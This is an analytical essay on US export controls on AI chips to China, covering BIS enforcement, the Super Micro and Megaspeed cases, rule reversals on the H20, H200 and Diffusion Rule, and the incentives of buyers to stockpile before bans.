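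The bureau's budget has also sent signals. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That was 10.5% of the total, which implies a budget of about $190 million. The Republican chair and the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee jointly challenged the decision. Six other senators, all Democrats, wrote that the administration was telling adversaries "it is open season on U.S. technology". Congress then raised the bureau's budget to about $235 million for 2026. A smuggler who followed the dispute would have learned that the White House and Congress disagreed about enforcement, and that funding could change from year to year.

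### Penalties for companies within reach

BIS has imposed large penalties on companies it can reach.

| Company | What it exported | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Disk drives to Huawei | 2020 to 2021 | $300 million in 2023 |
| Cadence | Chip-design software to a Chinese military university | 2015 to 2020 | About $140 million in 2025, including the Justice Department's share |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company | 2021 to 2022 | $252 million in 2026 |

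Applied Materials was penalized even though it had shipped through a South Korean subsidiary. All three companies have large American operations, so BIS could collect the penalties. None of them sold AI chips, and each paid two to five years after its last violation.

BIS officials think the penalties are still too low. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the bureau, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treated them "as a mere cost of doing business". According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), Peters wants to raise the maximum civil penalty from about $374,000 per violation to the $1.2 million that applies to arms exports. BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case. A longer deadline would help BIS pursue older violations, but by asking for it, BIS also admits that cases take a long time.

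In a joint statement with Commerce in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration. The departments did not explain what they were comparing. It is hard to see how total penalties could have risen that much, because Seagate's $300 million penalty dates from Biden's term, and eighteen times that penalty alone is $5.4 billion.

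### Prosecutions and the Super Micro case

For AI chips, the criminal part of the enforcement record is stronger. By the departments' count, prosecutors under Trump had charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network accused of exporting or trying to export $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

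The most prominent case came on 19 March 2026, when the department charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. One was a co-founder and senior vice president who left the board soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege, and still have to prove, that the men sent restricted servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Alvarez & Marsal valued the servers at $2.5 billion, while a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published in June by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), valued those the men allegedly conspired to export at about $510 million.

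The case exposed executives to possible prison sentences, whereas a civil fine falls on shareholders. Investors sued the company within a week, alleging that it had hidden how much of its revenue came from illegal sales to China.

It also embarrassed Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Days after the charges, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether such remarks had misled the officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

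Warren's later letter to Nvidia draws attention to a rule that gives some official warnings legal force. Whether an export is illegal often depends on what the seller knew. BIS tells sellers to investigate "red flags", and a seller who goes ahead without resolving one risks being treated as having known. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for diverted AI chips, including the use of intermediaries in third countries. Issuing the list took almost no money or effort, but it made ignorance harder to plead and so raised the chance that a case against a careless seller would succeed. The list has very little effect on companies outside the reach of American courts, such as a lab in Beijing.

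On 30 March 2026 the Justice Department's National Security Division adopted a policy under which a company that reports its own violation, cooperates fully and repairs its controls can expect the department not to prosecute. The company normally still has to hand over its profit from the violation. In the running example it would give up $10 million to escape an expected penalty of p × $40 million, so it confesses only if it puts p above 0.25, the same threshold above which it would have obeyed the rule in the first place. Few companies will therefore come forward if they think the government rarely detects violations.

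### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, bought more than $4.8 billion of the chips over roughly two years, according to Bragg (2026), in *These are the key players in the Nvidia scandal*. American investigators have examined whether some of those chips went to China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all American and local laws.

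The joint statement gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then "took the lead role" in a criminal investigation.

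The departments did not claim that the request for records prompted Nvidia's decision. If it did, it was one of the most effective signals in the chip enforcement record, because a private letter from investigators would have achieved within weeks what the government did not order publicly for another seventeen months. But other chip sellers could not see the letter, so they could not learn from it.

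How the case left Commerce is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that relied on unnamed officials. According to that report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case in August 2025 and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official responsible for BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials thought that Nvidia should not have approached the agents this way and that the emails might compromise the investigation. Commerce later paused its own work at the Justice Department's request.

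The order of these events does not show that the emails caused the transfer. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to stand aside to keep its interviews from complicating a criminal case. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book" and was "aggressively enforcing its rules". The joint statement credited Lutnick's department with "excellent work" and did not mention the emails.

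Very little happened in public for the next year. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later complained of "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Newspapers began reporting the suspicions about Megaspeed in October 2025. BIS could have put the company on the Entity List without proof of a crime, but it did not.

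In early November 2026 the press reported that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claims smears. Huang resigned as chief executive but returned within two weeks, after President Trump assured Nvidia's board that his return posed no threat to national security. Meanwhile, members of Congress demanded to know why Megaspeed was not on the list. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have made Commerce decide within 30 days and restrict the company in the meantime. Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

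BIS listed Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia on 23 November, hours after Huang's reinstatement. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes the licence requirement, which covers every item under American export controls and carries a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the entities were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that any had done so, and prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to defend itself.

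Some supporters of tighter controls doubted that the listing would work. American designers such as Nvidia have most of their chips made in Taiwan, and this listing lacked the footnote that usually extended earlier AI chip listings to foreign-made products. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether it could stop chip sales to Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A BIS spokesman disputed this, saying it was now unlawful to export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed wherever they were made, and a Commerce official added that existing rules already covered chips produced abroad.

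### What other companies could infer from the listing

Governments in the region reacted at once. Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026) reports that, the day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said every data centre operator in the country would be advised not to host, lease space to or serve the seven entities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use the city to get around American export controls. A few days earlier, the United States had threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Malaysia may have been responding to that threat as much as to the listing, but the two came too close together to separate their effects.

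For a chip reseller in the same business, the timing of the listing matters more than the listing itself. Suppose the reseller had watched a year of reports about Megaspeed pass without any action and had come to believe there was only a 0.1 chance that the government was tough. If BIS had then listed Megaspeed on an ordinary day, the reseller's estimate of the chance of enforcement would have risen from 0.18 back to 0.50. But a soft government might well list a company when Congress and the newspapers are demanding it. If the reseller puts that chance at 0.7, the listing raises its estimate only to 0.20, because it learns only that Washington acts in a scandal, and it can reasonably expect not to be in one.

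The delay would be less damaging if BIS had held off to protect the criminal case. Trump's explanation, that Lutnick did not want to upset China, points to a reason that will recur. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the worst interpretation. It reports claims by unnamed insiders that Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations, that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's own investigators turned to the FBI. These claims contradict the department's account of its record. If they are true, companies have been right to assume that discovery often had no consequences, at least at Commerce.

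Congress is now collecting evidence that could settle some of this. Three House committees began asking Huang for answers in early November, and senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. On 1 December Huang answered the House committees' questions for twelve hours. He said that as far as he knew Megaspeed had diverted no chips, that he did not believe he had given the former executive sensitive information, and that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties were openly sceptical. The committees questioned Teter on 2 December, and Lutnick is due to give a transcribed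 interview on 17 December. Companies that sell or rent out chips will want to know whether BIS ever came close to listing Megaspeed before the scandal and, if so, who stopped it.

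## Chip export controls: announcements and reversals

A company that studies whom BIS punishes also has to guess whether a rule will still apply when its goods are ready to ship. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the US government withdrew or suspended five positions on AI chips, four of which it had held for four months or less.

| Position | Adopted | Withdrawn or suspended | Time between |
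|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | Four months |
| Licence requirement that shut Nvidia's H20 chip out of China | April 2025 | July 2025 | Three months |
| Claim that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere breaks US rules | 13 May 2025 | By 16 May 2025 | Three days |
| Automatic controls on subsidiaries of listed companies | 30 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Six weeks |
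| Presumption of denial for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 | October 2022 | January 2026 | Over three years |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, such as Japan and Britain, could keep buying advanced AI chips with few limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed almost shut out. Most other countries, including Singapore, India and Switzerland, faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also introduced the first licence requirement for exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

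Two days before that deadline, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its head, Kessler, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to repeal the rule and then a replacement, but gave no dates. It "announced" a rescission on its web page but only "initiated" one in the PDF of the same release. The PDF was more accurate, because BIS did not repeal the rule for another eighteen months.

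Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, about the release's legal status. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to strike it down. Commerce argued that the release only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It found that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, but the instruction not to enforce was one because it applied to every exporter, governed future conduct, and was not part of a process that might still change it. The press release had therefore met the legal definition of a rule for a year, while the regulation it set aside remained in the federal code.

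The finding had little practical effect, since courts generally do not review whether agencies comply with the act. But it shows that exporters who relied on the release took a risk. Cases can be brought for up to five years, so a company that shipped in June 2025 without a licence that the Diffusion Rule required could be prosecuted until June 2030, well into the next presidency. The company could reply that it had trusted a public instruction from the head of the bureau, and a court would probably sympathise. The chance of a penalty was therefore small, but repealing the rule would have removed it.

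Exporters also remained unsure which older requirements still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document as its new controls on remote access. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the provision that applies American controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

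Foreign governments had protested against the Diffusion Rule, and BIS cited harm to relations with "dozens of countries" as a reason for dropping it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had all been in the capped group in January 2025 and escaped the caps in May. In November 2026 BIS cited the risk of diversion and required licences for chips going to those five countries unless the customers were American companies. Malaysia was included even though it had cooperated by introducing its own permits in July 2025 for re-exporting American AI chips. A government planning data centres that will run for ten years could conclude that protest can win a reprieve from Washington, but that neither protest nor cooperation will make it last.

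### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

In the same May 2025 release, BIS said it was issuing guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. By 16 May, BIS had issued an updated release, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Japan Times reported that BIS now spoke only of alerting industry to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips.

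BIS changed the press release but not the guidance. The original release had said that every use of the Ascend chips was illegal, whereas the guidance sets out a presumption that depends on the user's knowledge. It rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to deal in an item when they know, or have reason to know, that someone has broken or will break export rules in connection with it. BIS reasons that Chinese firms probably used American software or equipment to design or make these chips without the necessary licence, so a buyer may be handling the product of a violation. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance names three Ascend models, the 910B, 910C and 910D, as presumed to be covered.

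The new wording did not satisfy Beijing. China's commerce ministry had objected through the channel set up for trade talks, and CGTN (2025) reported that the ministry thought the softer language left the substance unchanged. Wang's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025) reports that the ministry went further on 21 May, warning that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS did not respond to a request for comment.

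This episode comes closest in the chip record to a test of wording alone, because the wording changed and the rule did not. Beijing's reaction grew stronger after Washington softened the wording. The simplest explanation is that Beijing objected to the rule itself, as its ministry said. But the first version may also have done damage that an unexplained edit could not repair, since a reader who saw both versions would assume that the blunter one showed what officials really thought. The dispute did not stop the trade deal the two governments had just made in Geneva. Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule* (2025) reports that by 15 May Beijing was going ahead with lifting its retaliatory measures as promised.

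Companies operating in both countries now faced contradictory threats. The Chinese threat was less believable. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* finds only one publicly known case under the relevant article since China passed the law in 2021. In that case, a European client cited American sanctions and refused to pay a Chinese company nearly 100 million yuan for an oil storage module. The Chinese company sued, and the client eventually obtained a US Treasury licence and paid.

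Unlike non-payment, a decision not to buy a chip leaves no clear record. Geopolitechs asks how anyone could tell whether a company dropped Chinese chips out of fear of Washington or for ordinary business reasons. A company can quietly follow the American guidance and call it a purchasing decision, so Beijing would struggle to punish the company even if it wanted to.

The American threat may have worked on at least one government. On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced that the country would deploy Ascend servers on a national scale. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation. The softened release was already public by then, which suggests the edit had not reassured Malaysian officials. But they also had other reasons for caution. Malaysia's data centres depend on Nvidia chips, and the country had escaped the Diffusion Rule's cap only six days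 earlier.

### The H20 chip and Lutnick's remarks

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping it just weak enough to need no licence under the American rules of October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a private letter that the chip would now need one, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. American news outlets reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to require a licence, so a Chinese buyer who relied on the news that week would have been misled.

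Nvidia had built the H20 chip for one market, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply commitments that it could no longer use. In mid-July it announced that officials had assured it of licences after all. The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* recounts that in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales in return for the licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected this money but had not published a regulation requiring it.

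On CNBC on 15 July, Commerce Secretary Lutnick explained the return of sales by saying that China was getting America's "fourth best" chip as part of a deal over magnets, and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology (*Lutnick outlines US trade strategy on China chips, steel tariffs*, 2025).

Lutnick was probably trying to reassure American critics that the sales would keep China behind. One of them, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, objected three days later in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese firms could mass-produce. To Beijing, however, Lutnick's words were an admission that Washington wanted a dependence it could later exploit. Chinese officials had good grounds to believe him, because he had no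 reason to invent such a motive while trying to sell chips. The word "addicted" was also badly chosen because, as Tom's Hardware explains, it recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the drug trade.

On 21 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found the remarks insulting and that this had helped turn them against the H20. According to Notebookcheck's summary, three regulators coordinated the response. Within a week of the interview, the cyberspace regulator had informally told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new orders.

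Beijing had other motives that could explain the decision. Well before Lutnick spoke, the press had reported that China's planning agency was discouraging the H20 through energy-efficiency rules that the chip did not meet. At the end of July the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, but American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, so the worry had some basis. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the official notices were strictest about government and national security work. Officials acting out of wounded pride would have had less reason to single out that work.

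The account that blames Lutnick also comes from unnamed people, who might rather cite an American insult than admit to protecting Chinese chip makers. The remarks probably affected when Beijing acted and how firmly, but they are less likely to have created the policy, which already had security and industrial reasons behind it.

Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover after the United States allowed them again. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips before the licence requirement stopped sales. In the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again, it sold about $50 million, roughly 1% as much, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected no change in the following quarter.

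Washington could close the market alone because a ban applies to sellers within its reach. Reopening the market also required that buyers want the chips, that their own government let them order, and that they expect the permission to last.

A rough calculation shows what this does to a seller. Suppose a chip made for China costs 50 to produce, sells there for 100, and is worth 10 anywhere else. If Washington takes 15% of the sale, production pays only when s, the chance of selling the chip in China, satisfies

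85s + 10(1 − s) > 50

This requires s to exceed 0.53, where s is the chance that Washington's permission lasts multiplied by the chance that Beijing allows the purchase. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, s is 0.48 and the seller should not produce the chip. Removing any one of the three obstacles would make production worthwhile. Without the 15% charge, s would only have to exceed 0.44. If Washington's permission were certain to last, s would be 0.6, and if Beijing were certain to allow the purchase, s would be 0.8.

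### The H200 chip

On 8 December 2025, about five weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving the same chip that day. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure of processing power.

In January 2026 BIS gave this permission a firmer legal form by publishing the rule that moved the chip to case-by-case review. The government takes its 25% share through a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It charges the tariff when Nvidia brings the chips into the United States for testing from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Buyers and sellers could read both measures, whereas they had learned the H20 terms from Nvidia's announcements and press reports.

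Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is almost fifty times its H20 sales a year earlier, although some of the increase must be due to the better chip. Sales at that rate would still come to less than a fifth of the roughly $50 billion a year that Huang had estimated China could be worth to Nvidia.

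By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Reuters attributed the limits to China's effort to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

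In 2026 Beijing restricted the H200, a much better chip than the H20, even though there had been no new insult. This suggests that it would have restricted the H20 even without Lutnick's remarks, and so weakens the theory that they lost Nvidia the Chinese market. The comparison is imperfect because officials may have remembered the remarks, and because Beijing let some H200s through while H20 sales had almost vanished.

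On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Washington had not announced that it was withdrawing the licences. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. After nineteen months of bans and permissions, the company's permission to sell was still legally in force. Harvey Jones, the new chair of its board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

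The history of reversals gives Chinese buyers a reason to avoid Nvidia. A company that trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, CUDA, will need compatible chips for years and will find it expensive to switch. If it gives a US export permission a 70% chance of surviving each year, it gives that permission only about a one-in-three chance of lasting three years. Domestic chips can therefore be the safer choice even if they are slower. Each reversal strengthened that case, even when it allowed more Nvidia chips into China.

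### The rule on affiliates of listed companies

The Entity List restricts only the organisations it names, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. On 30 September 2025 BIS published an interim final rule to close this gap. Under the rule, any company at least half owned by listed firms would automatically face the same restrictions.

On 9 October 2025, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. When he met Xi on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year, and BIS stayed the affiliates rule from 10 November.

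The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended it until 10 January 2027. China responded on 9 November by extending two of its own suspensions by two months. One covers 16 American organisations on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other covers companies on its "unreliable entity list", which bars firms from trading with China or making new investments there. Chinese exporters still have to apply for permission to supply the 16 organisations, so the suspension replaces a ban with case-by-case review, much as Washington had done with the H200.

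BIS did not assess in its notice whether American security needed the rule. It also said it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would save them for later. An exporter who wants to know whether the rule will return therefore learns more from the trade talks than from BIS. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as news about the truce.

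Such short notice is expensive for exporters. A firm that needs three months to check who owns its Chinese customers can't wait until 10 January to find out whether the suspension will be extended. It must either pay for the checks now or bet on another extension, which seems more likely after two suspensions in a row.

The Netherlands fared worse. The Dutch chip maker Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered it. American officials had warned the Dutch government about this in June 2025. On 30 September, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. Six weeks after the rule appeared, Washington suspended it, and the Dutch government suspended its own order on 19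 November. The Dutch minister said he had acted because of mismanagement at Nexperia and not under American pressure, but other allies still saw the Netherlands enter a dispute with China shortly before Washington suspended the rule.

### Did flexibility buy anything?

The case for this flexibility is that a rule the president can suspend gives him something to trade. Suppose that, on a common scale, the affiliates rule is worth 3 a year to American security and losing Chinese rare earths would harm American industry by 10. Suspending the rule to keep the minerals flowing is then a good bargain. Lutnick made this argument for the H20 sales when he linked them to magnets. The matched extensions of November 2026 also show that Beijing gives something in return and that each side can check whether the other has kept its side of the deal.

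This defence does not apply to the Diffusion Rule, which the administration dropped because it thought the policy was bad, not in exchange for anything from Beijing. It does not clearly apply to the H200 either, since Washington announced no specific Chinese concession in return, and Beijing then refused most of the chips.

Whether Washington gained anything by suspending the affiliates rule depends on why China restricted rare earths in October 2025. If Beijing was retaliating against the rule, Washington gave it up to undo a problem it had caused, and ended roughly where it had started. However, controls that broad probably took longer to prepare than the ten days that had passed since the rule, and China had already restricted some rare earths in April in response to American tariffs. The rule may have given Beijing an occasion to impose controls it was already able to use. In that case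 Washington did gain something from the suspension, although it was the removal of a threat and not a new benefit.

Trading a rule away also affects whether Beijing retaliates next time. Suppose a countermeasure does China 4 units of harm and brings it 10 units of benefit if Washington backs down. Beijing should use it only if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.4. If its estimate was 0.3 before October 2025 and 0.6 afterwards, the suspension made the countermeasure worthwhile. The deterrence condition then applies to Washington, whose officials must expect retaliation whenever they tighten a rule. The reported delay in listing DeepSeek is what one would expect if China had become better at deterring Washington.

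The revenue shares further damage the credibility of the controls. Taking 15% or 25% of the revenue does not remove any danger to American security from selling a chip to China, and if there was no danger, the ban was unnecessary. An official could argue that the payment compensates for a moderate risk, but neither BIS nor the White House has published a calculation to support that. Washington cited security when it asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Those governments can now ask why their companies should give up revenue to avoid a danger that Washington accepted in return for payment.

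Suspending a rule until a set date, with a stated concession in return, harms credibility less than granting a permission with no end date or stated concession, because the threat remains. If Beijing breaks its side of the truce, the affiliates rule can take effect on 10 January 2027 without BIS having to draft anything. Companies will learn most about how serious the threat is on that date. They would take it seriously again if BIS let the rule take effect after a Chinese breach. If BIS kept extending the suspension whatever Beijing did, they would conclude that they can skip the ownership checks.

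## Advance notice and the rush to buy first

Until the affiliates rule returns, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can buy American goods that its parent could get only with a licence. A subsidiary that expects the rule to return on 10 January 2027 has reason to order as much as it can before then, while one that expects Washington to extend the suspension again has no reason to hurry.

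A warning that people believe can increase the sales that officials want to stop. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called a similar effect in climate policy the green paradox. Oil producers who expect strict limits later have a reason to pump more now.

### How a credible ban brings purchases forward

Suppose a Chinese chip factory will need a certain American machine in a year. Buying it now costs an extra 15 in interest, storage and the risk that a better model comes out. If a ban arrives first, the factory has to use a worse machine and loses 60. If it puts the probability of a ban within the year at q, it buys early when

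q × 60 > 15

or when q is above 0.25. A vague threat that leaves q at 0.1 changes nothing. A firm threat that raises q to 0.8 makes the factory buy now, so the ban costs it 15. If the government had imposed the ban without warning, it would have cost the factory 60.

Credibility works against the government here because buying stays legal until the ban starts. The threat adds no penalty for buying today and only gives buyers more reason not to wait.

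The harm from a rush depends on what people are buying. Factories use up memory chips, so a buyer that doubles its purchases during four months of notice runs short eight months after the announcement instead of four. A chipmaking machine can work for a decade or more, so every extra one keeps producing long after the ban. Rented computing can't be stored, but a lab can reserve future hours by contract or use more hours now to finish training a model.

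A rush to buy before a ban also depends on how quickly sellers can deliver. If a seller takes six months to build a machine and the ban starts in three, the warning mostly adds to the seller's backlog.

### What buyers did before earlier controls

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict exports of some of them. The restrictions began on 1 September, but ASML could use existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The trade association SEMI found that sales of all chipmaking equipment to China rose 29% in 2023, to $36.6 billion, while world sales fell slightly. Sales to China rose another 35% in 2024.

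Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs, and Chinese companies were also building factories for older chips that the controls largely did not cover. Still, the Dutch government partly revoked one of ASML's licences shortly before it was due to expire, which suggests that officials thought the extra months were too generous.

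High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is easier to hoard. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and Chinese startups were stockpiling it in anticipation of American controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of the year. BIS published the controls on 2 December, and according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, companies had until 31 December to comply with those on memory. After months of rumours, buyers therefore had four weeks in which they knew the controls were coming. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had access to about 13 million stacks of memory from before the ban, enough for some 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each.

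Washington did better at limiting early purchases of the processors themselves. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. On 17 October BIS announced tighter rules that would take effect in 30 days. Six days later the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its chips immediately, so the companies lost most of the 30-day window as well as the 2024 deliveries.

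Something similar happened with Nvidia's H20. According to press reports in April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the previous three months. The success of DeepSeek's models had increased demand, but there had also been reports since January that Washington might restrict the chip. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April before the licence requirement blocked another $2.5 billion in sales, so most of the orders were not filled in time.

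A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani and colleagues found that when Chinese companies came under export controls, their American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of some $130 billion. Event studies like this one measure only what surprises investors, so the figure probably understates the cost of controls that had leaked. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, so a control can deter legal sales even when it does not set off a rush to buy.

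### When companies need notice

Companies need notice when complying takes preparation. A data centre operator that must refuse certain customers has to find out who ultimately owns each one, measure how much computing each uses and perhaps rewrite its contracts. Without time to do this, it will either break the rule by mistake or stop serving customers it could lawfully keep.

BIS gave four months' notice of the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), allowed comments until the day companies had to comply. During those months, buyers in the capped countries could order chips before the caps began, and opponents had time to lobby before BIS abandoned the rule.

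A government can give companies time to prepare without causing a rush to buy if it announces that the new rule will apply to purchases made during the notice period. In July 2024 the British government said that it would charge value-added tax on private school fees from the following January. It also said it would tax fees for those terms paid from the day of the announcement, so parents could not avoid the tax by paying early. This approach works only if the government can still reach the buyer or the goods later. BIS can't recall a machine from a factory in Shanghai, though it can make the machine less useful by restricting spare parts and repairs.

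### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For most of the past two decades, Chinese labs could legally rent American chips abroad that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Even the foreign subsidiaries that needed a licence to buy advanced chips could rent computing from someone else.

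Washington had signalled for years that it might end China's remote access to AI chips. BIS asked for public comments on the issue in October 2023. The House of Representatives passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and January 2026, but neither had become law by November. In August 2026 The Information reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* that officials were drafting a rule. By the end of the month, Wang (2026) had told the chip trade in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that data centres in South-east Asia might face new compliance requirements. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that officials could share the plan with industry as soon as September. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce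 Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the text was nearly ready.

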